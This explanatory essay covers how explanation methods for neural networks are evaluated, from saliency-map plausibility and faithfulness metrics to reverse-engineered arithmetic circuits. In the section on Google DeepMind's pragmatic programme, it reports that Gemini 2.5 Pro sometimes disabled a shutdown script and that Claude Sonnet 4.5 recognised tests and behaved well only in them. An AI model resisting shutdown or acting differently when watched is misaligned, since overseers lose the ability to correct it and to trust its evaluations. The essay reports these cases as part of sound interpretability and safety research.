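Misleading explanations do harm only if people act on them. The researchers reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 scans. The surgeons gave a first opinion, saw the network's grade with a heatmap, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the network and 3.82 for the 95 that did not.

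The researchers take this as indirect evidence that plausible maps make doctors more likely to accept the network's suggestion. An analysis that accounted for scan difficulty supported this interpretation. But some of the influence could run the other way, because a surgeon who had already reached the same grade as the network might rate its map more generously. With only two possible grades, a surgeon could also ignore the network and still agree with it.

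They also prove that plausibility which is unrelated to correctness cannot make a doctor and a network better together than the better of the two alone. Suppose the doctor accepts the network's answer with probability *p*, whether or not it is right, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Then

team accuracy = *p* × (network's accuracy) + (1 − *p*) × (doctor's accuracy)

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of the two accuracies. If the network is 90% accurate, the doctor is 80% accurate and *p* is 0.7, the team is 87% accurate, so the hospital would do better using the network alone.

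The picture changes if plausibility helps the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the doctor accepts 95% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the network's. The team is then correct in

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.947

of cases, which is better than either alone. The setup is simplified, since real doctors may weigh the network's answer against their own instead of choosing one or the other. Still, it explains why Jin, Li and Hamarneh would keep plausibility as a measurement. They want developers to check whether it falls when the network is wrong, without trying to raise it everywhere.

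They claim too much in one of their arguments. A plausibility score compares the explanation with a human one, and a faithfulness score compares it with the model. They reason that the two scores are independent given the explanation, but it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that plausibility cannot be an effective indicator of faithfulness. If two thermometers in a room have unrelated errors, their readings are independent given the temperature, but each is still a good guide to the other. Plausibility could be a similar guide to faithfulness if networks nearly always used the cues that people use and few methods behaved like E.

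Their reply to the argument that explanations are for people is stronger, and it distinguishes understanding an explanation from agreeing with it. *Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) illustrates this with a network that has classified a photograph of an insect as a bee. A heatmap that covers parts of the legs and the flowers has a plausibility of 0.4, and a reader can't tell what the network was responding to. A map concentrated on the legs scores 0.9 and is easier to follow. Adding the words "legs, flower" to the first map lets the reader see that the network relied partly on the flower, which is a shortcut, but the map's plausibility stays at 0.4.

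Neurosurgeons' comments on heatmaps support this. One compared getting a heatmap to asking what makes a car move and being shown a picture of the dashboard with several controls tinted red. Another didn't understand why the map highlighted those spots. They wanted to know what the network had found there, and moving the colour onto the tumour would not have given them that information.

### What convinces people

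In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues at Princeton tested whether people can use explanations to tell a right prediction from a wrong one. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, testing four methods on photographs of birds and everyday objects. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to typical patches from the training photographs. In most studies, the researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

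In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. They believed about 60% of the wrong predictions, with a range from 53.6% for ProtoPNet to 67.2% for Grad-CAM, both on birds. They believed about 71% of the right predictions on average. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.2, so a participant's belief was very weak evidence that the network was right.

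In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was correct. When the network was wrong, which is when they most needed help from the explanations, they succeeded 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

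Kim and colleagues also compared participants' confidence in the Grad-CAM predictions with the maps' pointing game and overlap scores. The correlation was close to zero, so these scores, which are used as substitutes for asking people, didn't even predict what people found convincing.

These studies concern whether predictions are correct, not whether explanations are faithful. A network might rely on a bird's wing and still name the wrong species, and a map highlighting the wing would then be both convincing and faithful. The participants were not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was far from real use. The results mainly weaken the hope that people who see an explanation will notice when something is wrong.

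### When the model stops behaving like a person

In psychology, belief bias is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already believe instead of by its logic. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People call this argument invalid more often than the same argument about cats, which concludes that no cats can fly.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether this bias affects comparisons between explanation methods. Participants read a question and a Wikipedia passage and tried to predict which words a network would select as its answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten words that an attribution method scored as most important highlighted in the passage. The method was either simple gradients or integrated gradients, a variant that adds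 up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

The researchers trained one network to answer the questions correctly, which it mostly did. They trained a second network to select the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. The second network would answer "Who founded Rome?" with "Rome".

Without explanations, participants predicted the odd network's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, even though they saw what the network had really selected after every attempt. Explanations helped a lot, but the better method depended on the network:

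| Share of the network's answers predicted correctly | Integrated gradients | Simple gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Odd network | 0.58 | 0.69 |

A researcher who tested only the normal network would choose integrated gradients, which was the worse method for the network that behaved unexpectedly. E and T show the same pattern. The pattern is notable here because participants were predicting the network's behaviour and were not asked whether they agreed with the explanation. When a network behaves much as a person would, people can do well on such a test by relying on their own beliefs.

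In a second experiment, participants saw explanations from two networks and chose the one likely to perform better. They chose correctly between the normal network and the odd one 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with simple gradients. The researchers then replaced the odd network with a mediocre one, which was clearly worse than the normal network but made no absurd choices. Participants were still right 85% of the time with simple gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. In half of their comments on integrated gradients in this comparison, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

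The experiments don't establish which method is more faithful. González and colleagues point out that it might be integrated gradients, and that engineers might make better use of that method than online workers did. If so, the participants marked down the more faithful method because its output looked irrelevant to them.

### Agreement as a first filter

Defenders of agreement can accept most of this and reply that they never meant agreement to be the final test, but that a method that can't find an obvious tumour isn't worth testing further. Nauta and colleagues say that examples that look reasonable pass a first test of "face-validity", but report that many researchers consider such examples insufficient on their own. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) sets out a framework for assessing explanation methods in which overlap with lesions marked by people is one of several checks and comes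 after a check on consistency.

The reply holds if the filter's threshold is low. If a laboratory drops every method that agrees with people less than half the time, it removes noise (0.10) and keeps T (0.765) and E (1.00). A second test, on cases where the researchers know that the network did something unexpected, would then separate E from T. But if the laboratory keeps only the method with the highest agreement, it drops T before the second test.

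The second test must also be one that E can fail. A consistency check would not work, because a method that always returns the expected explanation would pass it.

The filter works only on networks that mostly use the cues people expect. If half of a network's mechanisms were unfamiliar, T's agreement would fall to 0.425 and the laboratory would drop T. Before using the filter, researchers should check by other means that the network uses the cues people use, as they would with a positive control. Low agreement is not a good reason to discard a method when the network may be doing something new.

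Agreement is also much weaker evidence when developers tune their methods to pass the filter. Noise rarely agrees with people by luck, so agreement is normally evidence that a method isn't producing noise. But if a developer has adjusted a method until its maps fall on the tumour, the tuning could explain the agreement even if the method does not respond to the network at all.

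## The case for judging methods by intervention or by usefulness

A developer can tune a saliency method until its maps please a radiologist, but the tuning doesn't change how a fixed network responds when someone covers the tumour in the image. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by altering what it identifies as important and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Others judge it by what it helps people do, such as predict the network's next answer, repair the network or catch a fault. Neither test depends on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

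### Altering what an explanation names

Suppose an analyst thinks that a particular induction head makes a small language model continue A B C A B with C. To test this by ablation, the analyst runs the model normally and records the probability of C, say 0.90, then runs it again on the same sequence but replaces the head's output before later layers use it. Researchers call this activation patching when the replacement is the head's output on a different sequence. If the probability of C falls to 0.15, the head mattered for this input. The analyst should also ablate heads that the explanation leaves out, because if the probability falls just as far, the model may just be easy to damage.

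Researchers can do the same with the words in a text. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two widely used scores that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Let *x* be the text, *R* the words that an explanation marks as important, and *s* the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Then

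comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction weakens when the important words are deleted, and low sufficiency, meaning that it weakens little when only those words are kept.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Another dull, overlong Harlan Pike film" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Harlan Pike is an invented actor whose films had bad reviews in the training data.

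| Words marked | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, overlong | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Harlan Pike | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Most annotators would mark "dull" and "overlong", but the actor's name scores better on both measures. Method E, which always returns the expected explanation, would therefore score worse here than a method that returned the actor's name.

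Attribution methods score every word, so someone must choose how many of the top-scoring words to include in *R*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages over several choices, using the top one to five words for short texts and the top 1% to 5% for long ones. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapts these ideas to the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. One of its tests blocks part of the model's attention and measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers change.

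Deletion can miss words that the model used. If a classifier labels a review negative whenever it contains "dull" or "overlong", deleting just one of these words from a review that contains both does not change the label. Jacovi and Goldberg list deletion tests among the methods that assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which they describe but do not endorse. That assumption is false for this classifier, because each word affects the label only when the other is missing.

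### Inputs and signals unlike the training data

Removing or masking part of an input can produce something the model would not normally see. "Another Harlan Pike film" could appear in a real review, but "Harlan Pike" alone isn't a review, and no hospital produces X-rays with a black square over the tumour. If the output changes, the cause could be the missing evidence or the strangeness of what remains. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to common replacements, such as random words and arbitrary masks, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. With such replacements, the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs, which may have little to do with how it used the original word.

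The problem also arises inside networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many ways of altering internal signals often push them outside the range the network naturally produces. Whether this does harm depends on how the rest of the network responds. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) is about the harmful cases, in which the altered signal produces the predicted output by a route the network doesn't normally use, so a wrong explanation can pass the test. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen through a normally dormant pathway, though Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is.

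Some tests first fit a mapping between a network's signals and the steps of a proposed algorithm, then use that mapping to make changes in the network. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. If a test allows a mapping that flexible, we would learn nothing about the network from its passing.

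One remedy is to include the alterations in training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes replacing random words with a mask symbol during fine-tuning, a further round of training on a particular task. A statistical test then checked whether masked texts were unusual compared with the models' training data. The texts consistently passed only when fine-tuning had included masks. Passing does not prove that a text is typical of the training data, because the test can only detect unusual texts.

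Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, extended the idea to the whole of training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned from the start by filling in masked words, so a missing word is nothing unusual for it. They count importance scores as faithful only if the alteration is of a kind that the model met in training and the scores predict its effect closely enough:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

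Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

This remedy doesn't help check a model already trained without masks, because retraining would change the model being explained. A model that is good at filling gaps might also infer "dull" from "overlong", so masking "dull" could have little effect even if the model had used that word.

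### When the criteria disagree

Even with perfectly familiar alterations, researchers would have to choose what to measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that accepted criteria can rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Their example is a classifier with four input features, which could be words A, B, C and D. With all four present, the classifier gives its prediction a probability of 1.00. Deleting only A lowers this by 0.60, only B by 0.15, only C by 0.10 and only D by 0.05.

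An attribution method that reported exactly those four numbers would get a perfect score on infidelity, another accepted criterion. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the changes that an explanation predicts and the changes that occur. The method's two top words would be A and B, but other pairs do better on the other criteria:

| Words marked | Probability with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
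|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Infidelity ranks the explanation with A and B best, sufficiency the one with B and C, and comprehensiveness the one with C and D. The metrics disagree because each word's effect depends on which other words are present. Adding A raises the probability by 0.60 when the other three words are present, but A and B alone give a probability of only 0.05. The classifier isn't especially unusual, since adding a word never lowers its probability.

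Shanklin and colleagues don't consider any of these criteria mistaken. Marking a word can mean either that the prediction depends on it or that the marked words are enough to produce the prediction, and Shanklin and colleagues want researchers to decide which meaning they intend before scoring anything. The proof shows that the criteria can conflict, but not that they often do in real models. Still, a developer who reports only the criterion on which a method scores best could make it look more faithful than its rivals.

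Scoring by intervention is still better than scoring by agreement. Each number in the table is a fact about the classifier that anyone with access to it could check, while two networks that work differently can get the same overlap score. Intervention scores can still fail in other ways, and tests on planted circuits have found that some of these scores rank circuits wrongly.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

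*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argues for judging research by what it achieves. The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but the field's progress disappointed them. One obstacle was self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated component, so the ablation gives no clear result. In a companion post, Google DeepMind argues that researchers can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding.

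The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well. Each project should have a "North Star", an intermediate goal towards that aim. Since the systems that matter most don't exist yet, the team measures progress on a "proxy task", an objective task that can be done with today's models. Success on it should make researchers believe they are closer to the North Star.

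Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector, the difference between the model's internal activity on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The method partly repaired the evaluation, even though the researchers understood very little of how the model recognised tests.

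The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying simple methods first and developing complicated ones only if those fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They then stated in the prompt that shutting down took absolute priority, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

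The team's warning example is sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. For the first half of that year, it tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing what a lower error would allow anyone to do. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Neel Nanda said that, overall, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't expected, but simple probes and steering vectors beat them when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

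### Do accurate explanations help people predict a model?

If usefulness is the standard, it matters whether more accurate explanations are more useful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 participants and a simulated AI whose rule the researchers knew exactly. The AI sorted wavy lines into two classes by whether one short stretch contained an added peak or valley. Random bumps elsewhere made that stretch hard to spot, so participants could not rely on intuition or prior knowledge.

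Each line came with a heatmap showing where the AI had supposedly looked. The highlighted region matched the true one completely for one group, while for the others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. Even a perfect heatmap didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so participants had to work that out over 20 practice rounds with feedback. They then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more lines without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

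| Overlap with the true region | Average predictions correct | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants with perfect heatmaps clearly outperformed those whose heatmaps were 70% or 55% accurate. But the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Ranking methods with a user study of this size could therefore easily miss real differences in faithfulness. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so the results don't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help.

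Some participants also predicted the AI's decisions well without being able to state its rule. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, but only 12 of them named the right rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood more than they could put into words, since the lines were abstract. Participants' own sense of understanding was unreliable too. The 70% and 55% groups did little better than chance, yet 40% and 37% of them, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

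Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied explanations that language models write of their own answers, and used other language models in place of human participants. In a typical case, a model read a short description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient who differed in at most two recorded features. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

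gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over models, the gain was 42.8% for diabetes diagnosis but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Part of the shortfall, but not most of it, arises because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 35.6%, while perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have given 77.8%.

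Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### A useful explanation with nothing true in it

Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that would do very well if judged by usefulness. It highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who trusts only sensible-looking highlights would accept the 80 right answers and reject the 20 wrong ones, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

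Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance is "unrelated to faithfulness" and reflects only whether explanations look more plausible when the model is right. That seems correct for tasks where people judge a model's answers, but it is too strong for the prediction task that Baer and colleagues used. In that task, accuracy rose when the heatmaps were more correct and nothing else about them changed.

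A pragmatist could accept the imagined system as an excellent error detector and stop calling its output an explanation. Real systems could approximate it by using the model's confidence. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, confidence gave doctors in Hanoi a better sign that a verdict was correct than saliency maps did. This may be enough for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers. But the imagined system's highlights would badly mislead an engineer trying to repair the model, because they would point to words that played no part in the mistake.

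Google DeepMind replies that proxy tasks can themselves test understanding. Researchers can derive a falsifiable prediction from their explanation and check it. For example, they might look for the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from acting deceptively. Or, if they claim that a single direction in the network's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, they can test whether ablating that direction makes it comply. Nanda argues that researchers need such tasks, even before asking whether a finding is useful, because they can very easily fool themselves.

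The imagined system would fail a task of this kind. Suppose one word in a 20-word question determines the model's answer, and users have to identify which word to delete to change that answer. A random highlight would land on that word about 5% of the time, so the highlights would be no better than guessing.

A system that gives plausible reasons is harder to catch than one that highlights words at random. Mayne and colleagues tested something close to this when they replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanation described another model's reasons, but it helped almost as much:

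| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with borrowed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Borrowed explanations kept roughly 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit didn't depend on access to the model in question. Perhaps the models used similar criteria, in which case the borrowed explanations were largely true of both. On ordinary medical and business questions, giving the standard reasons may be enough to predict a model that behaves in the standard way. The researchers emphasise the remaining difference, which was small but consistent, and reasonably read it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

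Method E would also do well under those conditions, so predicting a model's behaviour correctly is strong evidence of faithfulness only when the model does something that other models and people would not. González and colleagues compared two attribution methods and found that the one that did better on a normal network did worse on a network that behaved oddly. The pragmatist's reply therefore works if the tasks include unexpected behaviour, as tests on models with hidden goals do.

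### Where human expectations can still enter

Researchers still have to choose what to alter. If they test an X-ray classifier by covering one organ at a time, they will never cover the timestamp in the corner. If they test a language model by deleting whole words, they won't discover that it relies on spacing. The results are facts about the model, but they cover only the changes that researchers thought worth making.

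This problem arises for internal signals as well as words, as in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs built a library of over 33,000 concepts that people can recognise, and trained the model to route much of its computation through them. Anything that doesn't fit goes into a remainder, which the company reports separately. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a signal labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Altering the signal would then have the predicted effect even though its label was incomplete.

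The choice of comparison also matters. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers had proposed for identifying those reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in risk score among the applicant's characteristics. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each characteristic 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

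Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one would then change nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of method should depend on what the notice is for. Choosing which question to ask is a human judgement, but the model's behaviour still determines the answer.

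When methods are judged by usefulness, researchers' expectations affect the judgment through the tasks they choose. Most of Mayne and colleagues' questions came from tables with named columns, such as age and chest pain, so their tests could reveal a model's reliance only on things somebody had recorded. Nanda's comparison of methods also depends on the task. A laboratory that tests only for concepts it can already name will prefer probes and may abandon sparse autoencoders, even though the autoencoders were better at finding unexpected things.

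Google DeepMind warns that researchers can also overfit to a proxy task. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal. It advises researchers exploring out of curiosity to check after about two weeks whether they can find a task that validates their findings, and usually to move on if they can't.

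That rule could filter out unexpected discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for using them, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world. The team grants that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

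## Whether trained networks compute in ways people expect

The comparison between methods E and T assumed that a network uses the cue people expect in 90% of cases, but how well human agreement indicates faithfulness depends heavily on the real share. If networks nearly always worked in the ways people expect, a surprising explanation would usually be wrong, and agreement with people would be a fair guide to faithfulness.

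The best evidence comes from reverse engineering, in which researchers work out a network's mechanism and test their account by intervening on the network. They have made the most progress with arithmetic, where the right answer is known and most people remember the method they learned at school.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Researchers like the task because a tiny network can learn it and they can test the network on every possible input. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on modular addition and reverse-engineered the algorithm it had learned, which researchers now call the "clock".

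The clock puts each number at an angle on a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 sits at 270 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. The two angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The network represents each angle by two coordinates, its cosine and its sine. To add two angles it needs the angle-sum formulas:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

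sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The coordinates of 9 are (0, −1) and those of 5 are (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas turn these into (0.5, 0.87), the coordinates of 60 degrees.

Few people would add 9 and 5 by multiplying cosines, but anyone who can read a clock can follow the idea. The formulas require the network to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which not every network can easily do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention heads, which it could use to multiply. They fixed the other's attention at a constant, so it could only add the two inputs together at that stage.

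Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but the one with fixed attention averaged the points for the two numbers being added. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), in the direction of 210 degrees. Other pairs that add up to 2, such as 1 + 1 and 11 + 3, have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the "pizza".

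The two algorithms give the same answers but with different strengths. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer, the score for that answer on one circle is

clock: cos(*a* + *b* − *c*)

pizza: |cos((*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*a* + *b* − *c*)

For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1. The pizza score is 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. A pizza network should therefore have trouble with opposite pairs, and it needs extra circles, with the numbers in a different order, to handle them.

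Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing all but one circle from each network. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of all questions right with one circle. With three circles, it got 91.4% right and the ordinary network got 100%.

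On each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Someone who expected a clock and tried no other formula might well have been satisfied with 75%.

### Whether these are really two algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed how different the two networks are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they argue that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

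In the trained networks, each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on one circle. These groups only approximate the lists in the theorem, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. The correct answer is still where groups from several circles overlap. McCracken and colleagues compare this to an algorithm that two programmers implement differently. On this view, the clock and the pizza could both correctly describe the details.

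Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the signals entering the neurons after the attention stage. These signals formed the same filled disc in the supposed clock as in the pizza. The statistics they measured on 703 trained networks were also almost the same for networks with ordinary and fixed attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

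If they are right, researchers partly misread the best-known mechanism in the field. But their evidence concerns the shape of the signals, and Zhong and colleagues had found that the two networks responded very differently to small changes in their inputs. Changing either input had almost the same effect on the output in the fixed-attention network (a similarity of 99%), but not in the ordinary one (33%). The pizza algorithm predicts this symmetry, which the clock algorithm rules out. An explanation that treats the two networks as the same also has to account for this difference.

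Researchers agree much more about the circles. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), trained networks could still do the task when researchers kept only the average activity and five wave patterns. Removing the patterns destroyed performance. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) points out that the original discovery required researchers to guess the mechanism before testing it. Its automated method found rotation in modular-addition networks without anyone specifying what to look for. This is good evidence that people did not impose the circles on the network, but it does not show whether the network uses the clock or pizza algorithm, since both start from numbers on circles.

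### Addition in language models

Nobody trains a language model specifically to add, and it could in principle have learned a method much closer to the one taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right.

They found that the models represent a number *a* approximately as a mixture of

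*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The *a* term puts numbers along a line, and each pair of cosine and sine terms puts them around a circle that repeats every *T* numbers. For example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with *T* = 10. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, so the researchers call the whole shape a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the first number changed, then replaced the activity at that number with what the helix formula predicted for the original number. If so, the score of the original answer should recover. The score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they put back the model's real activity for the original number, so the formula recovered about 86% of the effect. With a polynomial formula, the score rose by 3.09. In another test, on individual neurons, activity calculated from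 a similar formula gave about 75% of the performance of the real activity.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock. However, they could not isolate the step that distinguishes a clock from a pizza, in which a model combines the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*. They suspect that the model uses the angle-sum formulas for this step. Their experiments are strong evidence for the helix but much weaker evidence for the clock. They also included the circle for 100 in their formula partly because people count in tens, so their own expectations affected the formula.

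Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic. They concluded that the models use no single algorithm but a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular final digit. Each rule is crude, but 158 fits more of them than any other number does, so it gets the highest score.

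The researchers first used activation patching to find a circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance. This test shows which components matter, but not that they contain heuristics. To look for heuristics, the researchers sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by type of pattern, and a program could classify 91% of them.

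They then removed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on sums that didn't fit. The drop was only partial because each sum relies on several heuristics. Removing neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given sum lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero.

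They predicted that the model might get a sum wrong because too few heuristics applied to it, but wrong answers had more applicable neurons on average than right ones. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower for the sums it got wrong, which fits the general account but doesn't explain much.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The clock and the bag of rules are compatible descriptions of the same network at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked mainly at the overall arrangement of the activity, and Nikankin and colleagues mainly at single neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the types of heuristic as ranges, remainders, digit patterns, identical inputs and small sets of possible results. A neuron that responds to numbers with a particular remainder after division by 5 fits the remainder type, and it could also be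 part of a circle that repeats every five numbers.

After a small exploratory study, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggested that a neuron that responds to remainders may be part of a circuit for the units digit, and that one that responds to results from 200 to 290 may be part of a circuit for a higher digit.

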